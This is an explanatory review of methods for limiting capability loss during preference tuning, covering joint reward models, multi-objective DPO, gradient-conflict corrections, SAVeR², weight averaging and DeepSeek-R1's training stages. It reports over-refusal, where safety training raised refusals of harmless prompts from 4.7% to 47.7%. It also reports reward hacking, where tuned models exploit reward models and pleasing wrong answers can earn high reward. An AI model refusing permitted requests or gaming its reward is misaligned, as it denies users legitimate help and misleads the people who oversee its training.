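Reward models that score several qualities need annotators to rate each quality, which costs more than asking which of two answers is better. HelpSteer2, a widely used dataset, has about 20,000 examples that people rated for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. ArmoRM, a multi-attribute reward model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 585,400 rated examples. A small additional network sets the weight of each attribute.

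Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained both kinds of scorer on one network. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, $f_\theta(x,y)$. One output layer, $\mathbf{w}_S$, converts the list into a single preference score, and another, $\mathbf{w}_M$, converts it into a score for each attribute. The loss adds the usual Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs to the squared error on the attribute ratings $\mathbf{r}$:

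$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_S^\top[f_\theta(x,y_w)-f_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mathbf{w}_M^\top f_\theta(x,y)-\mathbf{r}\big\|^2$$

The ratings and the preference pairs don't need to share any prompts. The ratings should push the network to represent correctness and verbosity separately, so that the preference score relies less on a crude signal such as length. The plentiful preference pairs make up for the scarcity of ratings.

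RewardBench tests how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. These are the results for the single preference score of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, trained on 40,000 preference pairs with and without HelpSteer2 ratings:

| RewardBench category | Preference pairs only (%) | With attribute ratings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Hard chat | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Safety | 66.2 | 81.1 |
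| Reasoning | 58.4 | 62.7 |
| Average | 64.2 | 71.0 |

The attribute scores gained more from joint training, which raised their RewardBench average from 66.0% to 79.9% with a 7B Mistral model. An 8B version matched ArmoRM's 90.4% with 20,000 rated examples.

The reasoning row matters most for capability, but it improved less than every other row except ordinary chat, which had little room to improve. A scorer that picks the better of two reasoning answers 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, offers little protection against appealing but wrong answers. Another method in the comparison, which also trains the reward model to generate text, reached 77.0% on reasoning with the same pairs, although its average was lower.

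Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to tune a 2B Gemma model with PPO and to pick the best of up to 405 sampled answers. They judged the results with a "gold" reward model, a 7B model trained on far more preference data. Under PPO with the ordinary single-score reward model, the gold score rose slowly and then fell while the reward being optimized kept climbing. With the jointly trained model, the gold score kept rising. Averaging two separately trained scorers worked less well. In best-of-$n$ selection with prompts from a different source, the average did worse than the single-score model alone because the attribute scorer was weak.

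This is good evidence that attribute ratings make a reward model harder to exploit. But the gold score is also a preference score, so an increase doesn't show whether the tuned Gemma model kept its ability in mathematics or French.

### Preference and correctness in one training run

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) did measure a capability. The paper uses DPO instead of reinforcement learning and gives the model a separate output layer, or head, for each objective, on top of a shared network. Each preference pair trains the shared network and the head for its own objective. When the model is used, its next-token prediction is a weighted average of the heads' predictions, and the developer can choose any weights without retraining.

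For mathematics, the two objectives were accuracy and engagement, meaning how well an explanation holds a student's interest. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a calibrated judge model rated engagement, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Engagement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 50.1 |
| SFT on the preferred answers | 73.0 | 59.2 |
| DPO on all pairs pooled | 72.5 | 71.6 |
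| DPO with weighted objectives | 72.8 | 73.7 |
| DPO with separate heads, equal weights | 72.5 | 87.3 |

Accuracy rose slightly under every method, so there was no capability loss for separate heads to repair. They helped with engagement instead. All four methods trained on accuracy pairs as well as engagement pairs, which may be why none of them lost accuracy, but testing that would require a model trained on engagement alone. Shen and colleagues trained one for another baseline, which merges the weights of separately trained models, but in their main comparison they report only the merged model's score (72.6%).

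They also used the correctness signal after training. The model proposed several candidates for each step of a solution, and a scorer trained to predict which steps lead to correct answers chose among them. This raised the untuned model's accuracy from 68.5% to 79.9% but lowered its engagement from 51.3% to 45.5%. With the same method, the model with separate heads reached 80.0% accuracy and 85.5% engagement. Where answers can be checked, searching for a good answer raised accuracy far more than tuning did, but it required extra computation on every question.

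The other experiments are weaker evidence about capability because they rely on trained models for scoring. Helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness were measured only by reward model scores. In a tutoring task, one model simulated the student's next reply and another trained model scored that reply.

The most relevant case from a large developer is a short passage in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), NAVER Cloud's report on a Korean and English reasoning model. NAVER first used GRPO with verifiable rewards, giving 1 for a right answer to a mathematics, programming or multiple-choice problem and 0 for a wrong one. Further rewards covered format, the language of the answer and excessive length. NAVER set the format reward to the share of format rules an answer followed, because partial credit did the least harm to reasoning. It also dropped the KL penalty at this stage after finding that the penalty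 restricted exploration.

A later stage tuned the model on human preferences, again with GRPO. The reward model scored only the final response, which left the reasoning before it unconstrained. Even so, the team saw "a slight degradation" in the reasoning that the earlier stage had improved. They cite a similar pattern in the report on Qwen3, Alibaba's family of reasoning models.

NAVER's remedy was to run the two kinds of training together, mixing problems with checkable answers and prompts for the reward model in each batch. NAVER reports that joint training preserved the gains from both, but gives no reasoning scores from before or after the preference stage, or after joint training. Readers therefore can't calculate how much reasoning ability was lost or what share was recovered. The final stage of DeepSeek-R1's training also combined the two kinds of reward.

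When batches are mixed in this way, each prompt keeps its own reward instead of receiving a sum of rewards, and the two objectives interact only through the model's weights. The proportion of each kind of prompt sets the balance between the objectives, as $w$ does when rewards are added. The checks therefore protect accuracy on problems that have them, but on every other prompt a pleasing wrong answer can still earn a high reward. In this respect the method resembles replay, with old problems in place of old text.

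The KL penalty may have contributed to the capability loss in NAVER's model. For the preference stage, the team restored the penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 and used the SFT checkpoint as the reference. That checkpoint predates the reasoning training, so the penalty pulled the model back towards a version that reasoned less well. A developer who tunes on preferences after reasoning training should probably try the reasoning model as the reference before concluding that the preference reward caused the loss.

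### When objectives pull in opposite directions

Two objectives conflict when their gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, because a small step along one objective's gradient then makes the other worse. For example, suppose a model has only two weights, the correctness gradient is (1, 0), and the preference gradient is (−3, 1). Their average is (−1, 0.5), and a small step in that direction improves preference but lowers correctness. This happens because the preference gradient is larger, even though the developer weighted both objectives equally.

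The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for a direction that improves every objective. It combines the objectives' gradients using non-negative weights that sum to one, chosen to make the combined gradient as short as possible. A small step along the combined gradient improves every objective unless its length is zero, in which case no small step can improve them all at once.

Li and colleagues found a weakness in this. MGDA improves all objectives by the same amount, so an objective that has nearly reached its best level holds back one with far to go. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length (or by the length squared) and then applies the same rule. The table shows what a small step would do in the invented case, for a learning rate of one:

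| Method | Step | Change in correctness | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 3.5 |
| MGDA | (0.06, 0.24) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| GAPO | (0.03, 0.16) | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Both MGDA and GAPO avoid the loss of correctness, but they take small steps when the objectives conflict strongly. On Mistral-7B, reward models scored GAPO 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness, compared with 7.34 and 5.94 for MGDA. To save memory, Li and colleagues computed the weights from only the last layer's gradients, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the whole network.

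A developer using DPO can apply similar corrections without a reward model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one method, RACO, in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. The update starts from the weighted sum and adds a limited correction towards the objective that would otherwise do worst. They found that the correction could overshoot and favour an objective to which the user had given little weight, so RACO caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective.

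The test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of summaries, with human-judged quality and brevity as the two objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the objectives favored different summaries. With weights of 80% and 20%, simpler methods generally improved the more heavily weighted objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both.

No method can satisfy both objectives on a pair of summaries that they rank in opposite orders. One DPO loss increases the gap between the two summaries and the other reduces it, so their gradients point in opposite directions. With a weight of 80% on quality, the weighted gradients cancel when the model's implied probability of preferring the higher-quality summary is 80%. With equal weights, they cancel when the model has no preference. RACO's joint gains must come from other pairs, or from changes that affect many pairs,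 such as learning to leave out filler.

Giving each objective its own head is another way to handle conflicts between them. Shen and colleagues tested this on preference pairs in which the more helpful response was the less honest one. DPO on the pooled pairs lowered the untuned model's helpfulness score from 0.58 to 0.34 and its honesty score from 0.30 to 0.07. Separate heads, averaged equally, raised both scores above the untuned model's, to 0.61 and 0.35.

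Improving the trade-offs between rewarded objectives does not necessarily reduce capability loss. RACO's developers cite OpenAI's alignment tax as a reason for their work, but their main experiments score only the objectives they trained, such as quality, brevity and harmlessness. A method for handling conflicts between objectives can protect reasoning only if reasoning is one of those objectives.

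### Safety and reasoning rewards together

*SAVeR²* makes reasoning one of the objectives and is the most thoroughly measured test of this remedy. It briefly fine-tunes reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 100 harmful prompts paired with careful refusals, then trains them with GRPO on a mix of harmful prompts and reasoning problems.

An answer to a harmful prompt gets four scores, which are added with equal weight. They measure whether the reasoning recognizes the danger, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. GPT-4o assigns the scores using guidelines that another model wrote for each prompt. The team calls these rewards verifiable, but they are closer to a multi-attribute reward model than to the automatic checks used for mathematics and programming.

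When the safety gradient $g_s$ conflicts with the reasoning gradient $g_r$, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is negative when the gradients conflict. With a safety gradient of (−3, 1) and a reasoning gradient of (1, 0), the corrected safety gradient is (0, 1), which has no effect on reasoning for a small enough step. This holds only for the reasoning problems in the batch, and larger steps can still harm reasoning. The method also picks the reasoning problems that conflict least with the safety gradient, to keep more of it. This could leave out the problems on which safety training harms performance most.

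The comparison below uses the 7B model. The middle column is GRPO with a single reward for whether the response is safe, and all figures are percentages:

| Test | Before | Single safety reward | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 56.7 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.8 | 34.9 | 33.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 | 84.8 | 90.2 |
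| MMLU | 48.6 | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| Average | 65.5 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| Safety average | 44.0 | 78.7 | 92.8 |

On average, SAVeR² recovered 82% of the loss and was also much safer, so early stopping can't explain the result. That loss was only 3.7 points, compared with the 30.9 points caused by fine-tuning on flat refusals in *Safety Tax*. Despite the average recovery, the model's LiveCodeBench score ended six points below its starting level and slightly below the single-reward model's. At 1.5B and 14B, SAVeR² finished above the original average, but the single-reward loss was under two points in both cases, too small to make the percentage recovered very meaningful. A 671B version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU, but there was no single-reward run for comparison.

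It is unclear which part of the method is responsible for its results. Removing the reasoning problems lowered the 7B model's score by 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench, which is consistent with the idea that rewarding reasoning protects it. Removing the reward for agreement between reasoning and answer, which has no obvious connection with programming, also lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 3.6 points. Removing the gradient correction lowered the MATH-500 score by 2.5 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 1.2. The published LiveCodeBench percentages fit a test of 166 problems, so 3.6 points is only six problems, and chance could easily produce either 3.6-point drop.

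The reasoning tests also don't measure refusals of harmless prompts, which rose sharply. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and after SAVeR² training it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the training, with rewards for recognizing them as harmless and answering them well, cut this to 22.3%, reversing 59% of the increase. Safety fell by about three points. The version in the table above appears to be the one trained without these extra rewards, because the safety scores match exactly. If so, the 82% recovered share comes from a model that refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in this test, and the version with the extra rewards could have different reasoning scores.

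## The remedies compared and combined

The results so far come from different models, tests and baselines, so they don't show which remedy a developer should try first. Lin and colleagues compared most of the remedies on one model with one set of tests, and found that a simpler method, averaging the model's weights from before and after preference tuning, worked best. Several large developers combine remedies. One of them, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has published benchmark scores for every stage of its pipeline.

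### One model, one set of tests

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, which let them test replay. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, then ran ten rounds of rejection sampling on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the best answer to each. They tested it on common-sense questions, reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation. The steady falls in translation and reading comprehension described earlier come from this run.

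The team compared these remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keep the model from an earlier round | Rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
| Weight penalty | Charge for moving weights away from their SFT values, by the size of the change (L1) or its square (L2) | Five strengths of each |
| LoRA | Allow only a compact correction to each weight matrix | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
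| Knowledge distillation | Charge for changing the output probabilities on the tuning data | Three strengths |
| KL penalty | Subtract the penalty from the reward, using PPO | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Add random pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the tuning data |
| Model averaging | Blend the weights from before and after tuning | The full range of blends |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a correction to each matrix. The correction is the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has 128,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. When the team corrected only the layers that process each token separately, no rank below 512 gave a reasonable reward. When they also corrected the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, rank 16 was enough.

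All the methods that work without pretraining data lost some reward, but weight averaging had a better trade-off between reward and capability than nearly every other method across the settings tried, and it also beat a variant that averages weights during training. The paper charts most of these results without stating the values, so they show how the methods rank but not what share of the lost capability each one recovered.

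The remedies were not all tested in the same way. Early stopping and averaging used models from the ten-round run itself. To test remedies that change the training, the team retrained the SFT model on the best answers saved from that run. This difference in setup probably doesn't account for the ranking, because in *Retaining by Doing*, training on answers saved from a reinforcement learning run caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself.

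A larger KL penalty coefficient prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging had a much better trade-off. Lin and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of coefficients because PPO kept collapsing below 0.05, producing models that suddenly refused to answer or left sentences unfinished. OpenAI varied the coefficient a hundredfold for InstructGPT and also failed to recover the reading scores fully. Both teams, using different models, found that the penalty is weak protection for skills that the tuning prompts don't cover.

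The team also found that, at the same reward, rejection sampling preserved more capability than DPO. They caution that this comparison is unfair to DPO, which doesn't directly optimize the reward model's score. Elsewhere in the paper, they say DPO causes less alignment tax than other methods. Both findings can be true if DPO changed the model less and gained less reward.

### How much text the replay covered

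Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text was too small a sample of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data to cover every ability. In the main text they put the sample at about 0.01% of that data, and in an appendix at about 0.03%.

Neither figure fits their description of the procedure. They say that the tuning data is 400 million tokens and that a ratio of two means replaying 800 million. At their highest ratio, four, the replayed text would be 1.6 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the pretraining data. The 0.03% figure is right only if 400 million is the amount of replayed text. Even the 400 million is hard to reconcile with the rest of the experiment, because ten rounds of 2,048 selected answers would have to average nearly 20,000 tokens per answer. The best reading is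 probably 0.13%, but the paper's numbers conflict.

Replay's poorer result may have more to do with the kind of text replayed than with how little of the pretraining data it covered. Bethune and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting of web text in their smallest models while replaying a share far below 0.13%. In InstructGPT, too, replay restored a larger share of the few-shot loss on SQuADv2 than on translation, at all three model sizes. Both teams sampled their pretraining text at random, and random web text gives a model far more practice at following an English passage than at translating French. A developer who cares about translation could replay a larger proportion of translated text, which neither team tried.

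Replay also takes more compute than averaging, which requires no further training. At a ratio of four, the model trains on five times as many tokens as it would without replay.

### Averaging the weights

If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the SFT model and $\theta$ for those of the preference-tuned model, the averaged model has weights

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

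where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. A weight that tuning moved from 0.40 to 0.50 becomes 0.42 when $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 0.47 when $\alpha$ is 0.7. A developer can try a new value of $\alpha$ without retraining, whereas trying a new penalty strength means another tuning run.

One possible reason why a blend would do better than an earlier checkpoint is that a score changes little near its own peak. Suppose the tuned model has gained 2.0 in reward and lost 10 benchmark points, and that at a blend of $\alpha$ the gain is $2\,[1-(1-\alpha)^2]$ and the loss is $10\alpha^2$. Halfway between the two models, the blend keeps 75% of the reward gain with 25% of the loss. These curves are invented, but one would expect this shape if the SFT model were near a peak for old skills and the tuned model near a peak for reward.

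Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a simplified classifier. Two models each rely on $n$ features of the input, $n_o$ of which they share, and any feature can turn out to be misleading. If the models perform similar tasks, their result implies that the average is as accurate as a single model with

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{2n^2}{n+n_o}$$

features. Two models with 20 features each, 10 of them shared, are together worth about 27. If they share all 20, averaging gains nothing, and if they share none, the average is worth 40. A wider range of features is less likely to fail all at once. When the two tasks have nothing in common, averaging brings no improvement.

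The team reasoned that the early layers of a language model do work that every task needs, such as representing words, so averaging, which moves layers partway back towards their old values, should help most there. They divided the model's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the benchmark scores, so there was no trade-off for those layers. The same happened in models tuned with DPO and PPO. The result fits the theory, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that tuning mostly adds noise to the early layers.

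This led to a version called heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each group of layers its own $\alpha$ while holding their mean fixed. The team chose the values by finding the blend most likely to produce a set of about 2,000 high-reward answers from the tuned model. With three groups, the method improved on uniform averaging for rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Using six or nine groups gave slightly worse results, because the extra freedom raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension.

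A related method, AdaMerging, sets the blend of each layer using labelled examples of the task to be preserved. With reading comprehension examples, it produced a model that did poorly on common-sense questions. Fitting the blend to one old skill left the others unprotected, as rewarding a single objective does.

The team also applied heterogeneous averaging to two released 7B assistants, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma, with a mean $\alpha$ of 0.2. GPT-4 judged the answers:

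| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but only reading comprehension gained more than a point in both models. The table has no scores from before preference tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the loss averaging recovered. The differences in win rate are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that averaging made the answers less appealing. The judge here was independent of the team's own reward model.

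Lin and colleagues recommend $\alpha=0.2$ in general, because it reduced the tax in their experiments without lowering the reward. This result is surprising, since by their formula $\alpha=0.2$ keeps only a fifth of the change that tuning made. Perhaps the reward rises very steeply as $\alpha$ increases from zero, or perhaps they sometimes used $\alpha$ for the weight on the original model. A developer should test a range of values instead of adopting 0.2.

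Later work has used quite different blends. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models that were first fine-tuned for Wolof, a West African language, and then trained with DPO on 233,804 preference pairs. None of the pairs were in Wolof, so they did not exercise the newly added skill. The developers searched for the best weights for averaging the models. They chose 60% adapted model and 40% original straight after SFT, and equal parts of the original, SFT and DPO models after DPO. The equal blend keeps two thirds of the change made by SFT and one third of the change made by DPO.

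Averaging can also use the pretrained model in place of the SFT model. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averages a pretrained model with its instruction-tuned version, which undoes part of SFT as well. It reports that this restores calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) while accuracy stays the same or improves. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also describes the opposite, extrapolating past the tuned model ($\alpha$ above 1) to strengthen the effect of alignment training. This could also increase the capability loss.

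These studies use averaging in new ways but don't repeat the comparison with replay, LoRA and the penalties. The evidence that averaging performs best in that comparison still comes mainly from a 3B model from 2023, whose reward the team measured with its own reward model. In larger models that have gone through long reinforcement learning, the weights may have moved so far that averaging two sets of them no longer produces a good model.

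### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe four stages of training and name the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3:

1. **Dev1.** DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on thousands of solutions with readable, conversational reasoning. Most of the raw material came from R1-Zero, a separate model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone.
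2. **Dev2.** The model practised mathematics, programming, science and logic problems under GRPO. It earned rewards for correct answers, for the right format and for keeping its reasoning in one language.
3. **Dev3.** DeepSeek sampled several answers per problem from Dev2, kept the correct ones, and combined about 600,000 of them with about 200,000 general examples for another round of SFT.
4. **R1.** A second run of GRPO used automatic checks for reasoning problems and, near the end, reward models for helpfulness and safety.

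All three remedies appear here. The third stage uses rejection sampling with a correctness check. It is also a kind of replay, because DeepSeek reused part of the SFT data from its earlier assistant, DeepSeek-V3, for tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. The fourth stage combines several rewards.

The general examples made up 22% of the examples in the mixture but only 6% of the tokens, because they were shorter. According to the paper's supplement, they averaged about 1,400 tokens each, while the mathematics examples averaged 6,100 and the programming examples 7,400.

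These are the scores after each stage, with R1-Zero for comparison. All are percentages, except DROP, which is an F1 score:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
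| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 83.1 | 84.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.1 | 89.8 | 91.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 92.8 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 86.4 | 91.8 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
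| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Dev1 scores 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, but this is not evidence of forgetting, because each model was trained separately from the base model. R1-Zero had 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning that Dev1 never received. Guo and colleagues attribute Dev1's weaker reasoning to its small training set.

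Dev2 is easier to interpret because it differs from Dev1 only by reinforcement learning. Reasoning improved a great deal, while scores on the two preference tests moved in opposite directions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, also reports an ablation showing that one part of this stage, the reward for keeping to one language, slightly lowered performance. DeepSeek accepted this small alignment tax because the reward makes the reasoning easier for people to read.

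Dev3 gained 19 points on code editing and 6 on instruction following, but lost 5.5 on C-Eval, 3.3 on SimpleQA and 2.4 on DROP. Guo and colleagues credit the general and software engineering data for the gains on Aider-Polyglot and AlpacaEval. That is plausible for code editing, since software engineering examples entered the SFT mixture at this stage. But 600,000 reasoning samples were added at the same time, and their effect can't be separated from that of the general data using the published scores. It also matters whether the second SFT continued from Dev2 or restarted from the base model. If it restarted, as Meta seems to have done with Llama 2, Dev3 could have learned Dev2's skills only from the sampled answers.

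SimpleQA and C-Eval scores are low after each round of SFT and recover after each round of reinforcement learning. SimpleQA, for instance, rises from 17.8 to 28.2 after the first round of reinforcement learning, falls to 24.9 after the second round of SFT, and rises to 30.1 after the second round of reinforcement learning. The first round of reinforcement learning used mathematics, code, science and logic problems, which probably taught the model few new facts. SFT had therefore probably made the model worse at using knowledge it still had, and practice at reaching correct answers restored that ability.

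### The preference stage without a visible tax

The last stage most resembles ordinary preference tuning, and it caused almost no loss on these tests. AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7. Scores fell on only three of the 20 tests that Guo and colleagues report: two versions of MMLU, by 0.2 points each, and a Chinese test of factual recall, by 3.2.

Several features of the stage could explain this:

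- The model kept practising reasoning problems with automatic checks.
- General prompts and preference rewards entered only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that longer training on the preference reward may lead to reward hacking, so this amounts to early stopping for one reward.
- The helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary and left the reasoning alone, though the safety model read the whole response.

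The KL penalty is a less likely explanation. Its coefficient in the first run of reinforcement learning was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps. According to the preprint, the second run kept most of these settings. As with Kimi K2, such a penalty doesn't tie the model to its starting point.

Some of the preference gains may come from training the model to produce answers that AI judges rate highly. DeepSeek-V3, rather than human raters, judged the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model, using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, which also relies on a model as judge. DeepSeek did guard against one known bias by keeping preferred and rejected answers similar in length.

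R1 also scored below R1-Zero on two reasoning tests, by 4.3 points on GPQA and 9.3 on the Chinese olympiad, although it scored higher on AIME and on every programming test. The gap may result from training R1 to produce readable reasoning and pleasant answers. But the two models were trained differently from the beginning, so the gap can't be attributed to any one stage.

None of the 20 tests measures translation, the skill that suffered most in several earlier studies. DeepSeek acknowledges that worked examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse, and that it lags behind existing models at producing structured output. These weaknesses could be capability losses, but without scores from before tuning, nobody can say whether the training caused them.

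### Giving each step its share of the credit

Scores from before and after a training stage measure the effect of the whole stage. To measure the effect of one ingredient, a developer has to run the stage again without it, and even that can mislead when remedies overlap. Suppose plain tuning lowers a score by 10 points, replay alone recovers 6 of them, a correctness reward alone also recovers 6, and the two together recover 8. Both remedies look minor when removed from the combination, since removing either one lowers the score by only 2 points, but either looks essential when added to plain tuning, where it recovers 6. A developer needs all four runs to see that the two remedies recover mostly the same points.

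Few developers publish even one of these comparisons. The evidence for the combined recipes described so far varies widely in strength:

| Recipe and step | Published evidence |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT: pretraining text during PPO | Scores with and without it, at three model sizes |
| SAVeR²: reasoning problems during safety training | Scores with and without them, differing by only a few problems on one test |
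| DeepSeek-R1: reward for keeping to one language | An ablation showing a slight loss |
| DeepSeek-R1: general data in SFT, mixed rewards at the end | Scores before and after the stage, but no run without the step |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK: joint training on preferences and correctness | A statement that it preserved both gains |
| Kimi K2: added loss on selected samples | A statement that it improved generalization |
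| Llama 2: best samples from all earlier versions | A statement that it fixed the regression |

The developers' statements are still some evidence, because these teams saw unpublished internal results and had reason to drop steps that wasted computation. But a team under time pressure may keep a step because the model improved after several changes at once, as may have happened with Llama 2.

The most useful missing experiment on R1 would be fairly small. DeepSeek could take the model from step 1,300 of the final stage and repeat the last 400 steps with preference rewards alone. The scores would provide the "plain tuning" figure needed to calculate a recovered share, and would show whether including the reasoning problems prevented any capability loss. DeepSeek could then average the weights from the start and end of the repeated steps, to compare mixed rewards with weight averaging, the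 remedy that takes the least compute. Outsiders can't do this with the models that DeepSeek lists as released, which are R1, R1-Zero and smaller models trained on R1's answers.
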